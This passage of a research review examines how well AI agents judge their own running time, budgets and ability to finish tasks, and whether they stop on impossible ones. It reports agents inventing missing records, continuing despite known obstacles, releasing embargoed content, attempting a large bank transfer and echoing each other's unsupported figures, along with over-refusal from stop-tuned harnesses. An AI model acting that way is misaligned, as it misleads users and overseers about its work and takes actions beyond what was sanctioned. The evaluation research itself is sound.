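| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 | 0.89 |

These forecasts rose almost in proportion to the runtime, but this may not mean the models have improved. Telling a multiple-choice question from a research project is much easier than telling one programming job from another. Individual forecasts were still poor. Fable's were too long by a factor of only 1.3 on average, but they typically missed by a factor of 2.6 in either direction.

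In the August post, agents' forecasts were too long even for runs that scored at least 95%. Claude Fable 5's were 3.1 times too long and GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.9 times, so the main explanation can't be that agents cut runs short by giving up early. Letting agents read a program's documentation and try the program out before forecasting didn't make them more accurate, and Sol's forecasts got longer.

### Human time and agent time

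The blog post *Coding agents sense of time* argues for one explanation, that agents estimate how long a task would take a human even though they work at machine speed. In its example, Claude Code estimates that a feature will take three to four weeks, then builds it in eleven minutes. But a request for a plan doesn't specify who will do the work, so the estimate could be reasonable for a human team.

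Over 4,100 sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates for the human were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both gave slightly shorter estimates for themselves than for another AI agent. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only around 10%, much less than the difference between human and agent.

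Fable 5 estimated that LuaJIT, a large program, would take it 480 minutes and a human 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work. Neither model estimated that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, and both predicted that a person would do better on tasks that involve operating a desktop.

The models therefore estimate shorter times for themselves than for humans, but the estimates are still too long. On short tasks they hardly shorten the estimate at all, which fits the August post's finding that overestimates were worst there.

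### Misjudging time and misjudging quality

GPT-5.6 Sol overestimates how long its own work will take, even though it overrates its finished programs. An agent that was overconfident about everything should underestimate the time, as people usually do (the planning fallacy). Claude Opus 5 also tends to overestimate the time, although it underrates its programs.

These errors need separate corrections. A general instruction to be less confident might make Sol's scores more realistic and its time estimates even longer.

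The scores that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave themselves are harder to interpret. The researchers told these two models to estimate the score from their "own sense of effort", so they may partly have been rating how hard they had worked. The researchers asked Sol and Opus 5 just how well they had done.

An agent that overestimates time may attempt less than it could, as Kirgis and colleagues suspected of their research agents.

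### How much time has passed

An agent has better evidence after a run than before it, because its trajectory contains file dates, logs and reports of how long each test took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked the agents how long each had taken. With these time cues visible, Sol's answers were typically off by 7%. When the researchers deleted the cues, Sol's answers were off by a factor of 5.4, and those of Fable 5.1 and Astra by a factor of about 2.6.

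Much of this error came from short multiple-choice questions. On the other tasks, the agents were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0. The researchers also had to remove the models' hidden reasoning, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers until the researchers asked again for a best guess. Leaving out a number was sensible, since Astra had little information left to base one on.

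An agent without a clock can still estimate elapsed time from how much it has done. In 200 early runs per harness, the number of events in the trajectory correlated with runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own reports correlated slightly less, at 0.86 and 0.48. The August post claims that the reports contain information beyond trajectory length, but the later paper leaves this open.

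In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) proposed that models can convert an amount of text into an amount of time, and tested this by asking models to judge how long dialogues had lasted. They also found that models could shorten their answers for a user in a hurry without losing accuracy, and concluded that models have some awareness of time passing.

Garikaparthi concludes almost the opposite, but the two results are compatible. Text length is a fair guide to how long a conversation lasted but a much worse guide to how long an agent's run took, because one short command may start a program that takes an hour. In Garikaparthi's multi-step tasks, GPT-4o claimed to have taken 30 seconds when it had worked for ten minutes.

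Agents can also copy each other's estimates. The August post found in logs from the AI Village that an agent that had just seen another's estimate gave a number within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in similar cases when it had not seen one. In one exchange, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed this within 25 seconds and a third repeated it, which made the figure look better supported than it was.

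Timestamps make it much easier to tell how much time has passed, but agents don't always act on them. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compares models' and people's choices about whether to look something up again or rely on an earlier result. For example, a share price from a minute ago may be recent enough to reuse, but yesterday's is not. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on the paper's measure of agreement with people, and prompt instructions helped most models only a little.

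A clock reading is also of little use to an agent that doesn't know when it started. In one of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's runs, Fable 5.1 had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting its time from that reading, and answered after 15 minutes.

### How much budget remains

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can estimate how much more of their budget they need to finish a task. At each step, the agent had to give a lower and an upper limit for that amount, and to warn the user if it was unlikely to finish. The budget could cover the agent's own computation or the cost of its actions.

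The five frontier agents were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budgets on tasks they were unlikely to complete. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at judging their budgets, with a correlation of about 0.35. This estimate is rough because it comes from five agents in four environments.

Agents overestimate their running time but are too optimistic about their budgets. These findings are compatible because Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured the time until an agent stopped, whether or not it had succeeded, while Lin and colleagues asked what it would take to finish. Suppose an agent expects to work for an hour but stops after 20 minutes without finishing a job that needed three hours. It has overestimated its running time even though it underestimated the work required.

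An agent's forecast may be far too high for jobs it finishes quickly and far too low for jobs it can't finish. Setting a budget by dividing every forecast by three would therefore make the low forecasts even less accurate.

### Stopping early and filling the time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents how long to work. Each agent attempted every task three times with different requested durations, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable 5.1. When the researchers asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times.

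Fable stopped early on 89% of the longest requests, typically after less than a third of the requested time. In the later paper, the difference between the models was more than four times as large as the effect of changing the harness. Fable still ignored most requests in Codex, and Astra still followed them fairly closely in Claude Code. The August post had attributed much of the difference in running times to the harness.

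Astra's timing was good, but its forecasts of how long a task would take were still typically off by a factor of 2.9. An agent can stop on time by checking a clock, even if it can't predict how long the task needs. These results come from a single wording of the instruction and mostly from one run per request, so they are better evidence about the models' general habits than about any particular task.

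An agent may also stop early because it believes its context space, the amount of text it can take in at once, is nearly full. If it is wrong, it may rush or abandon work it has room to finish. There is little evidence for this. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that raising the token budget fourfold, to 32 million, barely changed a preliminary measurement of the time horizon, so the original budget probably wasn't cutting much work short. But an agent that wrongly believed it was running out of space could stop just as early with the larger budget.

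The METR researcher also suggests that agents might do moderately better with a prompt telling them not to give up early. This guess would be just as reasonable if agents stopped because they thought they had finished, rather than because they thought they were running out of space. Separating these causes would require giving all agents the same amount of space and telling only some of them that it was nearly full.

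More time often makes no difference to the result. Astra worked about 12 times as long on the longest requests as on the shortest, but its score rose on only 23% of tasks. Extra time can matter on some tasks, though. Fable scored 36% on one desktop task with 15 minutes and 100% with an hour.

Agents that used the full time didn't always keep working. The researchers read the trajectories of 49 Astra runs that ended on time, leaving out the multiple-choice questions. In 11 of them, Astra was still making progress near the end. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it seemed to have finished and put itself to sleep until the time was up. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a multiple-choice question, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

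## Experiments with tasks that cannot be completed

A forecast of success or running time is only useful if the task can be done. Some of the AI Village's worst failures came from impossible tasks, such as recovering a contact list that had never existed. Several research teams have since built impossible tasks by removing something necessary from tasks that agents can solve, to see whether the agent stops.

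The method separates judgement from ability fairly well. An agent may fail an ordinary task because it lacks the skill, but reporting that a file is missing takes much less skill than doing the work that requires the file.

Researchers have to test the solvable version too, because an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on impossible tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives credit only when an agent completes the solvable version of a task and declines the altered one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, because it fails one version in every pair. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

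### Removing a tool

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 impossible tasks from four existing tests of tool use. They first ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on the original tasks. When all three solved a task, the researchers removed the tools that appeared in every successful run.

Removing a tool may not make a task impossible if another tool does the same job. In one case, the procedure removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. Two annotators checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible.

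The prompt told each model to check whether its tools were sufficient before starting, to reply "STOP" if they weren't, and not to fill the gap from its own knowledge. Agents in ordinary use rarely get such a reminder. Even with it, all nine models often carried on without sufficient tools. The table shows results for five of them, averaged over the four tests.

| Model | Carried on with impossible tasks | Tokens used when it stopped | Tokens used when it carried on |
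|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Cheng and colleagues call the first of these figures the false-continue rate. Agents used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens when they continued as when they stopped.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved more of the original tasks than any other model, yet it carried on with more than half of the impossible ones. Lack of skill can't explain this, because it had solved the original version of every task in the set. Bigger models weren't reliably better either. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model carried on much more often than the 70-billion-parameter one.

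Dividing the work between two agents reduced the rate considerably. A planner listed the steps and the tools they required, and an executor then carried them out. Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but a pair with Qwen3.5-122B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor did so with only 2.6%. (The paper's introduction gives the average improvement as 54.6% to 17.5%, but these are the figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.5 as its planner. The averages over all the single agents and all the pairs are about 49% and 12%.)

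However, the researchers ran the pairs only on impossible tasks. A planner that stopped every task would have scored 0%, so the results don't show how many solvable tasks the Qwen planner would have refused. The paper also gives the pairs a combined score for both kinds of task, but that score uses the executor's success rate from runs without a planner.

Cheng and colleagues also report that models correctly answered hundreds of the impossible tasks, which they attribute to the models having memorised the tests. These counts look wrong because they match the number of tasks each model carried on with, for example 223 for GPT-5.5, and would be right only if every one of those runs had succeeded. Memorisation may still explain some cases, since the model answered without calling any of the required tools in 91 of the 100 cases that the researchers read.

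### Other reasons to stop

For AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments and ran 17 models on them. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. In the altered version, the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification, and stopping silently doesn't count. AgentAbstain includes eight reasons to stop, one of which is a missing tool.

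The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, got both halves of a pair right 59.5% and 59.4% of the time. The average was 45.7%. Results varied a lot with the reason for stopping.

| Reason to stop | When it becomes visible | Pairs passed, average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tools | Before acting | 67% |
| A tool fails | While working | 56% |
| A risk emerges | While working | 55% |
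| Missing detail in the request | Before acting | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | Before acting | 39% |
| High stakes | Before acting | 36% |
| Conflicting constraints | Before acting | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | While working | 28% |

Agents did best when a tool was missing or broken, the cases closest to knowing one's own resources. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined every task with a missing tool, counting only pairs whose solvable version they completed. GPT-5.5 declined 77.8% of them, close to its 76.5% in Cheng and colleagues' test. Agents had much more trouble with tasks that involved contradictory requests or conflicting documents, which an agent can fail even if it knows its own tools perfectly.

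Some of the altered tasks can be completed. For example, an agent may be able to make a high-stakes payment but ought to check with somebody first. The overall score therefore measures caution as well as the ability to notice that a task is impossible.

Completing the solvable version of a task did not predict whether a model would decline the altered version. Within each model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, averaging −0.10. Newer Claude and Gemini models correctly declined more tasks, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families completed more tasks but declined fewer of those they should have declined.

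The order of an agent's actions can matter as much as what it notices. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, with contradictory instructions for the new booking, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In another task, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

When agents failed on problems that became visible during the work, the evidence had already appeared in a tool's output 74% of the time. This doesn't prove that the agents recognised the problem, since an agent can read a line without understanding what it means for the task. But some clearly did, including GPT-5.4, which repeated a document's "Confidential – Embargoed" label and then produced the protected content anyway.

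A language model generated the tasks and environments, though three human annotators each judged at least 94 of a sample of 100 task-environment pairs to be well designed. Each model attempted each task once, so its overall score has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues did not test people, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from tasks that a careful person would also get wrong.

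### Knowing when a tool is needed

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what an agent knows from what it does. Their 1,076 tasks can all be completed. Of these, 310 need external tools throughout, 398 need none, and 368 need them for only some parts, such as a request for the capital of France and today's weather there. The researchers first asked each of 18 models which tools a task needed, without letting it do the task. Separately, they let the model work freely and recorded which tools it used.

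They scored both by dividing the number of tools that were both needed and chosen by the number that were needed or chosen. If a task needs only the weather tool and the agent calls both that and a search engine, it scores 1/2. On a task that needs no tools, the agent scores 1 if it uses none and 0 if it uses any. The tasks that need no tools serve the same purpose as the solvable halves in AgentAbstain, because without them an agent that always used tools would look good.

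On the 398 tasks that need no tools, some of the models with the most accurate judgments also had the widest gap between their judgments and their actions.

| Model | Judged that no tool was needed | Used no tool | Passed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 45% | 14% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13% | 19% | 96% |

On 39% of these tasks, GPT-5 correctly judged that it needed no tool and then used one anyway.

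According to the abstract, self-awareness is strongly correlated with task success. The results support this only for tasks that depend entirely on tools. On tasks that need no tools, the published figures for the 18 models give a correlation of about −0.67 between the pass rate and the combined score for knowing and acting. The models that called unnecessary tools tended to pass more often.

One possible reason is that the extra calls helped. An agent that looks up something it already knows may be wasting money or sensibly checking its answer, and the scoring counts both as errors. Li and colleagues also used the same labels for every model, deciding which tools were unnecessary from general rules about what language models can do, such as whether a job needs live data or heavy calculation. If a weak model used a tool for a sum it would have got wrong, the call could be labelled unnecessary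 even though the model may have judged its limits correctly.

### From recognising an obstacle to acting on it

The most direct measurements of the recognition-action gap come from Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*. They separate three things:

- "Know" is whether the agent judges correctly that a task is possible or impossible.
- "Act" is whether it then carries on or stops accordingly.
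- "Hold" is whether it keeps a correct judgement, and corrects a wrong one, when somebody asks it to think again.

Their tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents work by typing commands, and from a simulated retail help desk. GPT-5.5 was the agent in the main experiments. Some impossible tasks lack something essential, and others have requirements that conflict or leave too much open. A third kind, which the researchers call traps, look fine until the agent opens a file or an order and finds the problem.

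Suppose a user asks an agent to recover eleven records, but only five ever existed. The researchers score the agent's response on a four-level scale. M0 is recognising the obstacle, which here is that six of the records never existed. M1 is not faking a result, for example by inventing the missing six. M2 is formally abandoning the task, which on Terminal-Bench means writing a file called "infeasible.md", and M3 is doing so for the right reason.

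| What the agent does | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents six records without noticing anything wrong | No | No | No | No |
| Notes that only five existed, then invents six | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hands over five and explains the shortfall, but writes no file | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Notes that only five existed, but blames a damaged disk in the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes in the file that only five ever existed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

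Only the last response counts as fully correct, and only if the agent writes the file itself. In one version of the experiment, the harness could write the file, and it did so on 53 of 64 impossible tasks. If the agent hadn't been required to write the file, it would have got credit for all 53. If the user had asked for five records, the task would have been possible and the agent should have recovered them.

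GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle on 54 of the 64 tasks (84.4%) but responded fully correctly on only 26 (40.6%). It failed a later condition in just over half of the runs in which it identified the obstacle.

This gap of 43.8 points is probably larger than the share of cases in which the agent understood the problem and ignored it. The agent in the third row of the table arguably served the user well, but it still counts towards the gap. The test for M0 also searches the trajectory for cues, so it may credit an agent that mentions the missing item only in passing. The gap was 21.9 points in another run, which the researchers used as the starting point for improving the harness. That is still substantial, but the difference between the runs shows how much the figure depends on the setup.

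A similar problem appears in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Shayegani and colleagues (2025) call it "blind goal-directedness" in *Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness*. They wrote 90 desktop tasks that an agent should question because the goal is contradictory or impossible, the request is ambiguous, or the context makes the request harmful. Nine models pursued the goal anyway in 80.8% of cases on average. Agents sometimes acted against their own reasoning or justified an action only on the grounds that the user had requested it. Warnings in the prompt reduced the rate but left it high. The rate would be much lower on ordinary requests, since the researchers designed these tasks to provoke the behaviour.

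According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks as one factor in its July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

### Searching for a better harness

If an agent often identifies the obstacle but doesn't stop, changing the software around it, called the harness, might be enough to make it stop. Chen and colleagues tested this with an automated search that left the model itself unchanged. In each of eight rounds, a second copy of GPT-5.5 read the results and proposed three changes to the harness, such as a new prompt or an extra check before the agent finishes. The researchers then ran each version on the same tasks and kept the best.

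They ran some searches that rewarded only correct responses to impossible tasks, and others that also rewarded completing the solvable versions.

| Tasks | What the search rewarded | Correct on impossible tasks | Completed solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Stopping only | 45.3% → 93.8% | Not part of the search |
| Terminal-Bench | Both | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Retail | Stopping only | 42.2% → 60.9% | Not part of the search |
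| Retail | Both | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |

The increase to 93.8% shows that GPT-5.5 could respond correctly to nearly all of these obstacles without any new training. But the researchers measured all these gains on the same tasks they had used to choose the harness, with one run per task. Picking the best of 24 candidates this way favours those that scored well by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain an increase of nearly 50 points, but it could explain part of the smaller gains. A harness may also have become better at handling these particular obstacles than others.

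The results on new retail tasks, which the search had never used, suggest that this happened. Of these tasks, 32 were impossible and 32 were solvable.

| Harness | Correct on 32 impossible tasks | Completed of 32 solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 8 | 19 |
| Search rewarded stopping only | 8 | 9 |
| Search rewarded both | 10 | 19 |

Rewarding only stopping did not improve the agent's results on new impossible tasks, and it cut the number of solvable tasks the agent completed by more than half. The agent attempted all 32 solvable tasks, although one would expect it to refuse too many, but it got more of them wrong. The search seems to have changed something that interfered with the work itself, so counting refusals would not have revealed the drop in completed tasks.

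Rewarding both avoided this loss, but two extra correct responses out of 32 could easily be chance. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers don't have full results for the improved harnesses on new impossible tasks, so nobody knows whether the largest gain carries over. In three runs of 45 new solvable tasks there, the harness from the stopping-only search completed 55.6% and wrongly refused 4.4%, while the harness from the search that rewarded both completed 63.7% and wrongly refused 0.7%.

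Even the combined reward protects less well against agents that refuse every task than AgentAbstain's scoring of pairs does. The Terminal-Bench search had 64 impossible tasks and 43 solvable ones, and every success counted equally. An agent that refused everything, and gave the right reason whenever there was one, would have scored 64 out of 107 in that search but zero on AgentAbstain. The harness at the start of the search scored 58.

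Traps remained the hardest kind of task. After the search that rewarded both, the agent met a slightly looser standard, which drops the requirement for the right reason, on 4 of 9 traps in Terminal-Bench and 5 of 21 in retail. It met this standard on none of 11 new retail traps, with or without an improved harness. These failures matter for long tasks, where an obstacle may turn up after days of work. Liu and colleagues didn't find that late obstacles were harder in general, so the difficulty may lie in these particular traps, many of which depend on details such as whether a customer owns an order.

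### Asking the agent what it believes

Chen and colleagues also asked the agent, separately from its work, for the probability that each task was possible. On new Terminal-Bench tasks, these estimates separated possible tasks from impossible ones well, with an AUROC of 0.89 before the search and 0.88 after it. The agent's responses on the search tasks improved a great deal during the search, which suggests that better knowledge of which tasks were possible wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

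In retail, the estimates improved from an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.86 with the stopping-only harness and 0.83 with the other. But agents completed 9 solvable tasks with the stopping-only harness and 19 with the other. An agent's stated beliefs about whether a task was possible were therefore a poor guide to its usefulness.

To test whether the agent's judgements held, the researchers asked it once, in neutral words, to reconsider just before it finished. In retail tasks, it corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgements and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones. This improvement took only one extra prompt, but some corrections may have come from further work, because the agent could look at more evidence before answering again.

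The same request didn't help on Terminal-Bench. When the agent had failed to stop, it never went on to give a fully correct response. When it had stopped, it missed the full standard afterwards in 13.1% of cases. These figures aren't directly comparable with the retail ones because the standard was stricter after the request than before it. The request also made the agent refuse some tasks it could have done, 2 of 86 on Terminal-Bench and 12 of 347 in retail. A single polite request is a mild test, and an insistent user might change the agent's mind more often.

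### Knowing the task and knowing oneself

An agent can recognize that a task is impossible without knowing the limits of its own ability. For example, it may notice that only five records ever existed and still not know how good it is at recovering data.

An agent can recognize that a task is impossible yet misjudge whether its own work is correct. In AgentAbstain, GPT-5.2 declined every task with a broken tool whose solvable version it had completed. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding version of the model, predicted a 73% success rate for its fixes, but 35% worked. The tasks were very different, but the ability to spot a broken tool would not have helped the model recognize that its code was wrong.

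Experiments with missing tools come closer to testing self-knowledge, because an agent's tools are part of its resources. The missing tools are like the rooms and budget that the Village agents imagined they had. But in these experiments the harness gives the agent a list of its tools, so the agent only has to compare the list with the job. The Village agents had to notice limits that were not on any list, such as having no body.

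The right response also differs when the goal is open-ended. In these experiments, somebody else has fixed the task, so the agent should stop or ask. But an agent pursuing an open-ended goal that has planned interviews it can't hold should usually change the plan, since an online survey would serve the same goal. The scoring gives no credit for changing the plan, and an agent trained to abandon every impossible plan might give up on a study it could have completed by changing its method.

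Most of the runs were also short. The longest run in Cheng and colleagues' experiment lasted ten turns, so the agent had little time to forget an obstacle or become committed to a plan.

A fuller test would mix tasks the agent can do, tasks that are possible but too hard for it, and tasks that nobody can do. An agent that only checks for missing files would confidently accept the tasks that are too hard for it. An agent that relies only on its success rate might decline both those and the impossible tasks, without telling the user which ones a better agent could finish.

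## Step-by-step records of long runs, compared with failures on short tests

An agent that works for hours has many more chances to build on an earlier mistake than the agents in those short runs on impossible tasks. It may fail simply because a longer task has more steps that can go wrong, or because it misses an early error and builds on it for the rest of the run. Better self-knowledge would help much more with unnoticed errors than with task length. Researchers have tried to tell these causes apart by comparing success rates on tasks of different lengths and by reading trajectories step by step.

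### A constant rate of failure

METR derives a model's time horizon from a curve of its success rate against task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports two horizons for each model, one at a 50% success rate and one at 80%. METR (2026) enlarged the test set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation of why success falls with length. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the work, counted in the minutes a human would need. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

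S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Success halves with each further h, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Under Ord's theory, that model should complete 25% of 24-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take 3 hours 52 minutes.

METR's measured 80% horizons are usually shorter than the theory predicts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that they were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, so a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of two to three hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15, where the theory predicts 19. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. As an example of how large that noise is, *Why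 it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the theory could put its 80% horizon anywhere from 1.6 to 21 hours.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, k:

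S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6. With k = 0.6, a 50% horizon of 12 hours gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes. The theories differ far more on the 99% horizon, which is about ten minutes with a constant rate and 37 seconds with k = 0.6. Ord regards any estimate of the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain.

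The failure rate across a set of tasks can fall with time even if the agent becomes no more reliable during any of them. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a constant failure rate on each kind. Its half-life is 62 hours on the easy tasks and 4 hours on the hard ones. Its overall 50% horizon is then 12 hours and its 80% horizon is 2 hours 40 minutes, which is 4.5 times shorter and within METR's range. A single curve fitted to all the tasks would show a falling failure rate because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so its remaining successes are mostly on easy ones.

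Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao (2026) proved a stronger version of it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. No matter how precisely METR measured one of these curves, it could not rule out that the failure rate rises within each task. A mismatch with the 0.32 ratio is therefore evidence that the tasks don't all share one constant failure rate, but it isn't evidence that agents get better as they work.

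### Running the same task twice

Zhao solves this by looking at repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task of twice the length. In the example above, the agent has a 39% chance of completing a randomly chosen 12-hour task twice, and the same chance of completing a 24-hour task once. If the failure rate rises during a task, two successes are as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long, because the later hours of a task are riskier than the earlier ones.

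Zhao applied this test to METR's public records. In the newer task set, frontier models were typically about as likely to succeed twice at a given task length as to succeed once at a task 1.4 times as long. In the older set, the ratio was 1.3. This points to a rising failure rate, the opposite of Hamilton's finding.

Runs launched together might share a technical fault, which would make their results agree more often and produce the same pattern, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. In the older set, this comparison ruled out a constant or falling rate for all five frontier models. In the newer set, it could cover five models and ruled out such a rate for only three. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, the newer set no longer ruled out a constant or falling rate for any model.

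The rate may also rise because long tasks are harder per minute than short ones. Agents would then fail long tasks more often even if no error led to another. METR's data can't show which explanation is right because they never include the same task at two lengths. Zhao suggests testing this by cutting a task into shorter and longer versions, running each several times, and planting errors in some of the runs.

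People's success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. The people in METR's original study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would give 0.4%. Ord's paper gives 6.25%, apparently because it halves the success rate each time the length doubles. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. However, the human curve combines people of different ability, which would flatten it just as combining easy and hard tasks does.

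### Models that see their own mistakes

An agent's mistakes stay in its prompt, where they could lead to more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. They then varied the number of errors in the record of earlier answers.

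Models made more mistakes when the record contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models showed it too, but letting models reason before answering reduced it. Only the record changed, while the model and the task stayed the same, so the earlier errors must have caused the later ones. METR's success rates can't show whether one error leads to another.

A model can self-condition without any false belief about its abilities, since it may just be continuing the kind of text it sees. Adding numbers is also much simpler than the work people give to agents, which has fewer uniform steps and more chances to undo a mistake.

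### Where 2,518 runs went wrong

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 trajectories of agents doing realistic work. The agent worked in a computer terminal in 1,851 of them, fixed software bugs in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. The terminal and software runs came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers released a selection of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

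Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution. The annotators agreed fairly well on where the first mistake was (Cohen's kappa was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The published counts and percentages give roughly this picture.

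| | Agent solved the task | Agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators found a mistake | 343 runs | about 780 |
| Annotators found no mistake | about 810 | 588 |

Rahman and colleagues say that an agent "recovers" if it makes a mistake but still solves the task, which happened in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. They emphasise how rare this is, but the 588 failures in the bottom row, 43% of all failures, also matter. In these runs, the agent may have made a series of weak decisions, none of them clearly wrong, or it may not have been good enough. The discussion of first mistakes below does not apply to these runs.

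The researchers then had language models classify 6,967 mistakes from the terminal and software runs. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes, but about two thirds of these followed from an earlier mistake. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes. The most common type was a strategy that could not have solved the task.

The classification offers only a little evidence about self-knowledge. Errors about tools and the environment, such as assuming that a program is installed, made up 6.9% of all mistakes, and three quarters of these were new errors rather than consequences of earlier ones. Poor self-monitoring, which includes misjudging progress, made up 4.3%. "Overconfidence" was one of the 88 types on the list, but the classifying models never used it.

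The agents may still have been overconfident. Each mistake received only one label, and an overconfident agent's mistake would usually also fit another, such as a false assumption or stopping too early. An agent that chose a hopeless strategy may well have overrated its chances, but only a forecast of its success would show that. Two models that classified the mistakes also agreed poorly on the exact type (a kappa of 0.30), though reasonably well on the broader groups.

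### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

In the software runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, or about 14 times as often. In the terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%, a difference of about 11 times. Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error spreads through the rest of a run.

Hard runs could produce much of this pattern even if errors don't spread from one step to the next. Suppose the agent gets half its steps wrong in the 5% of runs that are too hard for it and 1% wrong in the rest, and that no step affects the next. A wrong step would still follow another wrong step 37% of the time and a correct step 2.3% of the time, a ratio of 16. METR's curves have the same problem, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks looks like a change over time.

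There is better evidence that some errors do spread. In the self-conditioning experiment, they spread when only the history changed. In the agents' trajectories, the share of mistakes that were new, rather than consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. These figures depend on a language model's judgement of what caused each mistake, but a second model's judgements showed a similar decline. The effect is probably real, but the ratios of 11 and 14 don't measure its size.

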